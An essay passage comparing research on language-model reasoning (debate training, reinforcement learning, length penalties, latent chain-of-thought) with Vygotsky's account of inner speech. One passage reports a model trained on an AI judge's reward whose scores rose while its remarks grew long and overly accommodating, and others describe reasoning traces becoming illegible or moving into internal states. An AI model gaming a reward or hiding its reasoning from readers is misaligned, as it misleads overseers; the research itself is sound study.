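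A single model trained in these ways gained 4.8% on average and did only slightly worse than a live debate. The gain averaged 4% to 6% on problems like those in training and 1% to 3% on other kinds. Step-by-step scoring was the most reliable method. Gains were largest in mathematics and smallest on medical questions, where factual knowledge matters more than reasoning.

The main comparisons set the trained models against an untrained single model and a live debate, so they don't show that the debate caused the improvement. In most of the experiments the debaters were copies of a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the learners were much smaller, so a learner could have improved by studying a better reasoner's work. Ruling this out would require training the same small models on an equal number of correct solutions that the large model had written alone, including ones where it caught its own mistakes.

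It is also uncertain how much debate adds. Several models writing several rounds produce far more text than one model answering once, and more text often helps by itself. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single models and groups of models the same budget for thinking, and the single models did better on questions that require combining several facts. Its debaters, however, were told to reason in private and pass on only their answers, so an opponent saw a conclusion without the reasons for it, which is a poor imitation of an argument between people.

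Other researchers have varied which models debate and what they learn from it. *MAD-OPD* (2026) tells its two teacher models in the second-round prompt that they don't have to agree, a precaution against the overly agreeable partners that Musat and colleagues warned about. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems alone and to judge between conflicting answers, using problems on which its own attempts disagreed. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) and *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* both train without known answers, and the latter reports that debate gives a better training signal than a majority vote. Without known answers, though, a model could learn to repeat the confident mistakes that groups of models sometimes agree on.

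### Whether the dialogue survives

In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on final answers alone and found that it learned the particular task but generalized poorly. Their full method also has the learner practice reasoning steps and corrections, but it doesn't preserve the exchange between debaters. Their stronger model reduced each debate to separate solutions, and the step-scoring network rewarded good steps whether or not they answered an objection. Luo and colleagues report that the resulting models checked and corrected themselves more. As with the traces that Kim and colleagues studied, though, self-correction need not involve two points of view.

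Yi, Mueller and Lee, in *Latent Agents* (2026), tried to keep the exchange itself. Their method has two stages that roughly follow Vygotsky's order. First they fine-tuned a single model on the structure of debates, a stage that the education site DAIR.AI describes as learning from transcripts to take turns, criticize and revise. Then they shortened the written debate through reinforcement learning, limiting the length of the model's output and changing the rewards during training. The final models did as well as a live debate or better while using up to 93% fewer tokens.

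Vygotsky's child shortens her speech because she has no listener to explain things to, but here the researchers imposed the limit. Models under that limit might drop the arguing and keep only the habits that lead to good answers.

According to a summary of *Latent Agents* on the site Paper Notes, the trained model still has separate "agent subspaces", patterns of internal activity that correspond to the different debaters, which the researchers could strengthen or weaken. So the model seems to have kept the separate debaters as well as the outcome of their debate. But a model fine-tuned to write several debaters' lines would need some way to tell them apart, and might keep it after they had stopped influencing one another. A sharper test would use problems that the model first gets wrong and then corrects. If weakening the critic's subspace made the model leave those errors uncorrected, while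 weakening an unrelated pattern of the same size did not, the critic's objections would still be helping the model correct itself.

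## Does the reasoning come from text or from reinforcement learning?

The games and debates in the last section gave a model some kind of partner to learn from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no partner, and its developers skipped the example solutions that models usually train on before reinforcement learning. Its reasoning must have come from its pretraining text, from the reward for correct answers, or from both. If the reward only draws out reasoning that people had already written down, the model has adopted a finished product, as the skeptics hold. If the reward reorganizes that material, the model has gone through something closer to the transformation Vygotsky described.

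### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's researchers left out human examples because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. As training went on, the model began to check and revise its work. To track this, three experts chose ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

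The traces were growing longer over the same period, which would raise the count of almost any word, and the researchers mention no adjustment for length. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and they say this made both accuracy and length jump. The surge in "wait" may therefore be partly due to this change.

The researchers call one passage from partway through training an "aha moment". The model had to add up the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. It squared the equation twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, announced an aha moment and started again from the beginning. The equation it had reached was correct. It only needed to be factored:

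$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + a^2 - a = (x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a)$$

The printed excerpt ends before the model finds this, as it is about to repeat the second squaring of both sides. The excerpt shows that the model had begun to interrupt itself, but not that the interruption helped.

Other researchers soon questioned whether reinforcement learning had produced this behavior. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite three studies that found it in base models, one of them titled *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They also give an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no further training. In the problem, each of a town's 900 residents owns some of four things, and the model has to find how many own all four. The model first got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible and started again.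 Its second attempt ended in a false equation, which it also identified as wrong, and its third gave the right answer, 73.

Yue and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but the last attempt contains two arithmetic errors of 100 that happen to cancel out. Still, the model had caught two failures without any reinforcement learning. The researchers picked their examples by hand from 2,048 responses to the hardest questions, so this example shows that a base model can check its own work, but not that it often does.

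### Habits the reward can build on

If self-checking starts in the base model, models that already do more of it should gain more from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both began with low scores on Countdown, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

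The researchers looked for four habits in the models' output: checking results (verification), abandoning approaches that aren't working (backtracking), breaking the problem into smaller steps (subgoal setting), and starting from the target (backward chaining), for instance by looking for a number that divides 75. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and it improved as verification and backtracking became more common. Llama hardly showed the habits at any point. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them but still seldom backtracked.

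Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions in which another model, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, had displayed the habits, and repeated the training. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when all the example solutions had wrong answers, which suggests that the gain came from the habits rather than from correct answers. Examples with an empty reasoning trace, or with one padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%, so extra length alone can't explain the gain.

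This result also gives more reason to suspect that Kim and colleagues' dialogues helped their models because they contained corrections, not because they had a second speaker.

Reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, depending on which ones appeared together in the examples. When the examples contained all four habits, backtracking and verification increased while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But when the examples contained only backtracking and either subgoal setting or backward chaining, both habits persisted.

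Gandhi and colleagues then asked whether ordinary text could supply the habits. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text. The researchers selected documents that contained the habits, had a model rewrite each as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had, but it improved little when the researchers instead used the same amount of mathematical text chosen for its lack of the habits.

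This is strong evidence that what a model gains from the reward depends on the text it learned from. It doesn't show that unedited human writing is enough, because the rewriting gave every document an explicit train of thought. But even a rare habit can occur very often in the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a large model.

### What a model takes from the text

A model could retrieve answers from its pretraining text, or learn methods from it that work on new problems. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked the models 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line, and estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers.

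Measuring a document's influence exactly would mean retraining the model without it and comparing the results, which would take far too much computation. Ruis and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample.

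Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Many of the most influential documents showed how to do the calculation, as a formula or as computer code. A page that explains slopes helps with all of these questions, unlike a page that gives the height of Mount Everest, which helps with only one question.

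This counts against a crude version of the skeptical view, in which models recombine finished answers. What the models took from text was general, like the father's rhyme, which works on any pair of shoes. But somebody had still written these methods down, and the questions were easy. Ruis and colleagues also measured the text's influence on how probable an answer's wording was, which is not quite the same as its influence on whether the model gets the answer right.

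Some of the preparation for reasoning may not need human subject matter. *Procedural Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, reports that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics improved the later pretraining in several areas. It compares this to infants stacking blocks before they move on to more sophisticated reasoning. If this is right, a model can learn part of what it needs from patterns that no one ever used to communicate, which neither Vygotsky nor the skeptics would lead us to expect.

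### Many tries by the base model

Researchers usually give a model one attempt at each problem, or average over several. Yue and colleagues gave the base model and its trained version many attempts each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. They call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they collected $n$ attempts, of which $c$ were correct:

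$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, are all wrong.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Its average success rate with one try at each problem rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 tries at each, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

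Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. A smaller base model could solve 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and its trained version could solve 19 of the same problems and no others. In programming, however, a list of about 50 problems includes one that only the trained model solved.

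Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers to a set of school-level problems. For 24 of the base model's 25 questions, they found at least one attempt with valid reasoning.

They also followed a model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Stage of training | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries |
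|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss in the last column was small at first but grew as training continued. Three other reinforcement learning methods ended slightly above the base model. Over the last 300 steps, the model's one-try score on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its score on new problems rose by only about 3 points. The model was probably adapting to those particular 2,000 problems, so a larger and more varied set might have narrowed its range less.

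Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to how the reward works. Training strengthens or weakens attempts that the model itself writes, depending on their reward. An attempt that departs far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense and gets no reward, so training favors what the base model already produces. They add that the base model assigns the trained model's solutions as high a probability as its own most typical ones, though they checked this on only two problems.

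Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their finding. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million attempts in training, while the run in the table produced about 460,000. They didn't test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so their finding may not hold for the model that started the dispute.

### Learning when

Yue and colleagues measured which problems models can solve, but not what changes inside them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the difference between reasoning models and their base models using a few components. Of the nine reasoning models they studied, four had learned through reinforcement learning alone, four had learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, had done some of each.

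They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward that step when a program adds it to the base model's internal state. Then they ran the two models side by side, with the base model writing the answer. Wherever the two would have chosen different next tokens, the program identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking and added the matching vector to the base model. They called this combination a hybrid and calculated how much of the reasoning model's advantage it recovered:

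$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

On school-level word problems, for example, one large base model scored 69.5%, the reasoning model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap between the other two.

Recovery averaged about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning alone, although the program steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. It averaged 11% for the models trained by imitation and about 20% for QwQ-32B. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already take, while imitation teaches it new ones.

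The hybrid had a lot of help, however, because the reasoning model determined when to apply the vectors, and the researchers had trained the vectors to make the base model match the reasoning model's next token. The hybrid also recovered less of the gap on harder mathematics, between 49% and 60% for the two largest models trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The rest of the gap could be something new that those models learned, or something the vectors were too crude to reproduce.

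Kim and colleagues strengthened a conversational feature in one of the imitators. That model's hybrid recovered almost nothing, which suggests that the model learned its way of reasoning by copying DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned from conversational examples, so the steering experiment gives little evidence about what a reward for correct answers brings out by itself.

### When rearrangement amounts to a new ability

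Both Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues find that the trained models mostly use abilities their base models already have. How much this limits the trained models depends on what counts as having an ability. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. Yue and colleagues grant this but answer that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of tries.

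If a problem takes 20 correct choices in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each choice to 98%, it will solve the problem about two times in three. The base model could already make each of the correct choices, but a test with 1,024 attempts would almost certainly find that only the trained model could solve the problem. The debate over whether reinforcement learning "creates" or "elicits" reasoning is partly about whether to judge a model by its individual choices or by its complete solutions.

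Training could hardly produce that result from the hard problem alone, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never earn a reward. The model would have to practice on shorter problems first. The title *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) directly contradicts the answer Yue and colleagues gave to nearly the same question. A curriculum orders problems so that the learner meets each kind when it is ready for it. Vygotsky's zone of proximal development rests on a similar idea, but the child also has someone to help her.

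The finding that reinforcement learning teaches timing also weakens the comparison with children less than it may seem to, because the girl with the shoelaces learned timing too. The words of the rhyme were her father's, and she learned to say them to herself when she needed them. Vygotsky held that the function of speech changes before its form does, and a model that learns when to check its work has given a new function to something it could already write. Gandhi and colleagues also saw the form change. Early in training, Qwen would comment that a result was too high, and later it went straight to the next attempt without commenting.

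### Thinking about what somebody will say

In most of these experiments a program could check the answer, which is rarely possible in conversation. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small Qwen model to predict the next remark in everyday conversations, using 11,118 dialogues that people had written to resemble ordinary talk. In one version the model first wrote a thought $z$ about the conversation so far, $x$. Training then increased

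$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

where $y$ is the remark the person actually made. This is the average, over the thoughts the model might write, of the log-probability it then gives to that remark. A thought earned credit if it made the real remark easier to predict.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the remarks without any thinking. They also trained it with rewards from another language model, which judged how well each predicted remark matched the real one in meaning and completeness. Two people then chose between the model's remark and the real one without knowing which was which. A score of 50% would mean they had no preference.

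| Training | Log-probability of the real remark | Judges chose the model's remark |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Fine-tuning on real remarks | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Thinking, rewarded by the real remark | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| AI judge, no thinking | −4.4 | 0% |
| AI judge, with thinking | −10.2 | 0% |

When an AI judge supplied the reward, the model's scores kept rising while its remarks became long and overly accommodating, and thinking made this worse. With the other reward, thinking helped. In one dialogue about a sick child, the fine-tuned model had the mother suggest that the child go to the doctor, while the model that had learned to think first had her call the doctor and stay at home. The judges compared only 100 remarks, so the gap between 47.25% and 49.75% could be due to chance, but the improvement in log-probability is larger.

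This study uses other people's words to judge the model's thoughts, which makes it closer to Vygotsky's account than the Countdown experiments are. But those people had finished speaking before the training began, so no one could react to what the model predicted. If it predicted a tactless remark, the training only compared that remark with a line someone had already written.

### What a child's practice has that the reward lacks

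A father can correct each loop his daughter makes, while DeepSeek's checking program checked only a model's final answer. Yue and colleagues note that in this kind of training the model gets one turn with the checking program and can't revise its answer in response. They think a longer exchange with its surroundings might let a model learn to do things its base model couldn't.

Her father can also make the task easier by holding one of the loops, whereas the model learns nothing from the reward when every attempt fails. The correction she hears is in words, which she can then use herself. The reward comes without words, so any words of correction in the model's trace have to come from its training text or its own attempts.

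The child and the model both learn from their own attempts, so what they can learn depends on what they can already do. Vygotsky thought a child's new ways of thinking had to grow out of those she already had. Similarly, Llama gained little from the same reward that greatly improved Qwen until Llama had acquired some habits the reward could reinforce.

Children and language models may differ in how well a habit lasts. The children in Keeney's memory experiment later stopped rehearsing, although it had improved their scores. Llama kept backtracking after learning it from a few examples, because attempts that used it kept succeeding and training reinforced each success. Better scores apparently did not have this effect on the children, who may need a reason to keep using a method as well as evidence that it works.

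## Is shortened machine reasoning like condensed inner speech?

Vygotsky expected the speech a child directs at herself to become shorter and stranger as it becomes more useful to her. The written reasoning of language models can change in similar ways. Its wording sometimes becomes odd during reinforcement learning, though nobody intends this. Developers also shorten reasoning traces on purpose, by penalizing length or fine-tuning on terse examples. Some researchers have trained models to replace written steps with latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numerical states.

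### One problem in sentences, equations and internal states

Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She finishes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend on them? A model that reasons in full sentences might write, "Each crossword takes 10 minutes, so 3 crosswords take 30 minutes. Each sudoku takes 5 minutes, so 8 sudokus take 40 minutes. Altogether Carmen spends 70 minutes on the puzzles." A model fine-tuned on terse examples would write only "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70."

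Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, gave this problem to a model that writes no steps. They used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, which they had trained with a latent reasoning method called Coconut. The model went through a series of internal states and then answered 70. To see what the states contained, they worked out which tokens the model would most probably have written at each one. The most likely tokens for the first state included 3 and 10, and the second state gave 30. The fourth included 5 and 8, and the fifth gave 40. The sixth had 30 near the top again, and the seventh gave 70.

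A person doing the sum in her head might say only "thirty, forty, seventy." Vygotsky's predicativity would lead us to expect this, since she already knows about Carmen, the puzzles and the numbers in the question, and only the results are new. The equations leave out Carmen and her puzzles but repeat the numbers from the question, so they are only partly condensed.

### Odd wording that nobody asked for

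DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and reports that models reasoned significantly better when they could mix the two languages than when they had to use only one. The benefit may be small. *x1* (2026) compared a multilingual model with the model it was built from. On translated AIME problems, the net gain was 0.85% among answers that mixed languages more than before and 0.11% among those that mixed them less. On school-level problems, the gains were 0.26% and 0.21%.

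According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), models mix languages in their reasoning traces but tend to give the final answer in the language of the question. Training scores the final answer but not the reasoning steps. This resembles Vygotsky's distinction between speech for others, which stays ordinary, and speech for oneself, which becomes peculiar.

Mixing languages differs from condensing inner speech, however. Bilingual people also switch languages when they talk to each other, so mixing isn't unique to speech for oneself. A Chinese word in an English sentence keeps its dictionary meaning, and switching doesn't omit what the thinker already knows. Someone who reads both languages could follow the trace.

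Other traces would be hard for anyone to follow. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from late 2025, trained small models on mathematics problems under varying conditions, starting from models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Several versions became accurate but wrote traces containing nonsensical tokens, especially at high sampling temperatures, which make the choice of each token more random.

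Vygotsky would have expected some private vocabulary. Tolstoy had observed that people who are very close give words special meanings only they understand, and Vygotsky thought inner speech develops the same kind of idiom. A nonsensical token could be such an idiom if the model used it consistently to stand for something. But reinforcement learning rewards a successful attempt as a whole, so it strengthens a token that appeared by chance along with the steps that solved the problem. The link between nonsensical tokens and high temperatures makes this second explanation more likely, because more randomness puts more stray tokens into every attempt. One could test it by replacing the odd token with another and checking whether the rest of the solution changes.

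Skipped steps are a better match for condensation. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still omit reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. Similarly, Kitty could read Levin's initials because she already had most of the sentence in mind. The model in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments may have begun to do something like this when it stopped remarking that a result was too high. Comparing the result with the target makes that clear, so the model dropped what the context already supplied.

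### Paying for shorter traces

Long traces cost money and time, so developers often add a length penalty to the reward. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) computes one by comparing the correct attempts at the same question. Leaving out some detail, a correct attempt $o$ at question $x$ earns

$$R(o) = 1 - w(x)\,\frac{|o| - \text{mean}(l)}{\text{std}(l)}$$

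where $|o|$ is the attempt's length, the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct attempts, and $w(x)$ sets the strength of the penalty according to the question's difficulty. Wrong attempts earn 0, and attempts that exceed the maximum length earn −1. Suppose three correct solutions to Carmen's problem take 30, 60 and 90 tokens, and $w$ is 0.1. Their rewards are about 1.12, 1 and 0.88, so training favors the shortest.

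A formula like this counts tokens regardless of what they express, so it gives the same bonus for leaving out Carmen's name as for leaving out a check of the arithmetic. But a model that leaves out something it needs will get more answers wrong and lose the larger reward, while it can usually leave out what the question already states without making more mistakes. A length penalty could therefore push a model toward predicativity without anyone planning it.

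A penalty on length does harm when a problem needs the steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested several designs on a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Penalizing the length of the whole trace shortened it by more than 56% on average. Applying the same penalty to every step badly damaged performance on hard competition problems such as the AIME's. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps did better, with an average accuracy of 53.4% and 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, which varies the penalty from step to step, matched that accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

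A gentler way to shorten a trace is to train the model on terse examples. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on solutions to school mathematics problems, written either in sentences or in tagged equations like those for Carmen's puzzles. On four test sets, the models trained on sentences averaged 56.9% accuracy with 62 tokens of reasoning, and those trained on equations averaged 57.0% with 21 tokens. At least on problems of this kind, removing two thirds of the text did not reduce accuracy.

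On Vygotsky's account, a person who shortens her inner speech would keep the results of the steps and drop the numbers from the question, while the equations keep both. The equations are also clear to any reader who has seen the question. The models never went through a fuller version of the equations, because their makers chose the short format for them, so any shortening took place in the examples.

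### Taking the written steps away

The subtitle of *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes teaching models to "internalize" the chain of thought step by step. Deng, Choi and Shieber start with a model that has learned to write out every step, then remove the steps a little at a time as they keep fine-tuning. The idea of internalizing reasoning goes back to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which compares a model that skips its written steps with people who jump straight to the conclusion once they have thoroughly internalized a concept.

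In one example, the model multiplies 12 by 34. Long multiplication splits this into 48 + 360, which makes 408. The model writes numbers with their digits reversed so that it can work from the units up, so its full reasoning is "8 4 + 0 6 3", followed by the answer "8 0 4". The next stage of training removes the first 8, and the model has to write "4 + 0 6 3" and the same answer. Later stages remove the 4, then the plus sign, and so on, until the model writes the answer directly after the question.

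The method removes several tokens in each pass through the training data. Each removal changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues occasionally remove a few more tokens than the schedule requires, to prepare the model for the next stage. The method worked less well when it removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, or when it started removing tokens from the end of the reasoning.

With this training, GPT-2 Small multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps. It was 11 times as fast as the version that wrote every step, which needed about 246 tokens and was always right. A copy trained only on questions and answers got 29% of four-digit problems right and none of the nine-digit ones. Accuracy fell more on school mathematics problems, where a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored 68% with written steps, 51% after they had been removed, and 38% when trained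 without them.

Defenders of Vygotsky answered the evidence from aphasia by saying that language may build an ability that people can then use without it. GPT-2 Small is a clear case of something like this, since it needed the written steps to learn but not afterward. This doesn't show that people's abilities develop in the same way.

The model's reasoning shortens very differently from inner speech as Vygotsky described it. Halfway through the training on 12 × 34, the model writes 360 but not 48. It drops 48 because that partial result comes first, even though it still needs it to reach the answer. Predicativity would instead drop what the question already contains. By the end of training, the model writes nothing between the question and the answer, so there is no condensed speech to compare with a person's.

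### Thoughts that go back into the model

Coconut, the method behind the example with Carmen's puzzles, replaces the missing steps with the model's continuous internal states. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They argue that most words in a reasoning trace only make it read fluently, and they cite evidence that the brain's language regions are largely inactive during many kinds of reasoning.

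A language model normally turns its final internal state into a token, and then converts that token back into a list of numbers as input for the next step. Coconut skips the token and feeds the internal state $h$ straight back in:

$$\text{input} = [\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\ h_i,\ h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,]$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of numbers for token $x$. Training begins with written steps, as in the method of Deng and colleagues. Each stage replaces one more written step with one or two internal states, until no written steps remain.

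The training only requires a state to help the model predict what comes next, not to summarize the step it replaces. Hao and colleagues hoped the model might find better ways than words to represent its reasoning. But when they trained it to use internal states from the start, without the written steps, it scored 14.4% on school mathematics problems. A model that answered immediately scored 16.5%, and one trained in stages scored 34.1%. Replacing the states in the staged model with filler tokens gave 24.1%, so the states did more than give the model extra time.

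CODI, a method from 2025, uses written reasoning in another way. As *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, one version of the model writes out its steps, and a second learns both to answer correctly and to match the first version's internal states at certain points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained two small models with each method and compared them on a set of school mathematics problems. The token counts include the answer:

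| Training | GPT-2 Small | Tokens | Llama-3.2-1B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.8% | 3.2 | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| Written steps | 41.6% | 31.0 | 59.4% | 29.7 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 35.7% | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 56.0% | 13.2 |

CODI matched or nearly matched written reasoning with well under half the tokens. Coconut lost much of the benefit in the larger model.

### What the internal states leave out

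Three of these four latent models showed something close to predicativity. Their states usually encoded the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for a complete correct solution among the most likely tokens for each state. They found one in only 8% to 17% of the problems these models got right, but in 65% to 71% when they let numbers from the question fill the gaps. The models had apparently kept what was new and left out what the question already supplied. The fourth model, the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, also encoded many of the input numbers, as it did with the 3 and the 10 in Carmen's problem.

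Their search covered only the ten likeliest tokens, and a number missing from those could still be present in the state in some other form. As a further check, they changed numbers in the question. If crosswords took 11 minutes instead of 10, the state that had given 30 should now give 33. For the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, they confirmed a full line of reasoning in 67% of its correct answers when all three changes had to produce the expected result, and in 93% when one was enough. They still don't claim that the model uses the reasoning they recovered.

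Vygotsky also thought that words run together in inner speech. Xie and colleagues tested something comparable by compressing short runs of written reasoning, each into a single internal state. When they compressed random runs of two to five tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the GSM-Hard problem set fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they left the numbers as text and compressed only the words around them, accuracy reached 51.8%. The internal states were a good substitute for phrases such as "so the total is", but they didn't preserve exact numbers. In the Delaware word that Vygotsky cites, by contrast, the parts for "obtain", "boat" and "us" can still be recognized.

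Another version of their system comes nearer to Vygotsky's idea that the sense of a word outweighs its meaning. It builds each internal state from real words:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\, e(v_i)$$

The $v_i$ are the model's $m$ most probable tokens at that point, and the $q_i$ are their probabilities. A state might be mostly "30", partly "thirty" and partly "half". Like a word saturated with sense, such a state has no single dictionary definition. But Vygotsky's "sense" includes the feelings and memories a word brings up, while the state combines only tokens the model might have written next.

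The mixture does resemble Vygotsky's description of thought itself, the level he placed beneath inner speech. His example is seeing a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street. The speaker has the boy, the shirt and the running in mind at once but has to put them into words one after another. Fernyhough likewise says that the perspectives in condensed inner speech are present together.

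Hao and colleagues made a similar claim for Coconut. In one logic puzzle, the model had to trace which made-up categories a character, Alex, belonged to. After its first internal state, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to the category "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lay on a different branch. Hao and colleagues concluded that the model had kept several paths open and then narrowed them down. On puzzles of this kind, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps.

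Later work makes this hard to accept. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short on two sets of logic puzzles, including the one with Alex's puzzle. Even with no internal states, the models nearly always gave the same answer. Hao and colleagues had already found a hint of this, because a model that went through the same stages of training without internal states scored 95.5%. The gain came mostly from the training. Even if several paths were open at once, they would be possible next steps, not points of view in the usual sense.

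*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes another weakness. When researchers give Coconut or CODI more internal states, training becomes unstable and the states grow so alike that they lose their separate meanings. *SIM-CoT* (2025) addresses this by adding a helper network during training that learns to turn each state back into the written step it stands for. This suggests that such states remain useful as long as training ties them to words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) goes further and aims for the same savings using only discrete tokens. Vygotsky insisted that inner speech, however abbreviated, is still thought connected with words, and engineers now seem to have a practical reason to keep that connection.

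Recent latent models have also begun to outperform written reasoning on harder problems. On four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 37.5% with 5,466 tokens. Trained with Latent-GRPO, a 2026 method that applies reinforcement learning to latent steps, it averaged 41.7% with 1,649 tokens. Xie and colleagues raised this to 43.4% with 1,546. Vygotsky expected the function of inner speech to grow as its outward form shrank, and these results fit that expectation better than the earlier ones, in which the short form at best matched written reasoning. The new results come from a single base model, though, so it is too early to say how general the gain is.

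### Why the words disappear

Vygotsky argued that a child's speech to herself gets shorter because she is her own listener and already knows the subject. A language model is in much the same position from the start, because the same parameters write every line of a trace, with the question and everything written so far as input. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer during reinforcement learning without a length penalty, which suggests that having a listener who knows the subject is not enough to shorten speech.

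People can safely leave words out of inner speech because they know the subject, and they also have a reason to do so, since, as the Grenoble and Lyon researchers suggested, stopping early saves work. DeepSeek's reward gave the model no incentive to be brief. A length penalty adds one, and in that respect it is less artificial than it looks. It is also close to Watson's account, in which silent speech gets shorter as the speaker finds short cuts.

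Using fewer words limits a model more than it limits a person. A person who says only "the gap" to herself can think about it for as long as she likes. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a shorter trace gives it less computation and less room to store partial results. This is a good reason for traces to stay long on hard problems, and it has no counterpart in Vygotsky's theory.

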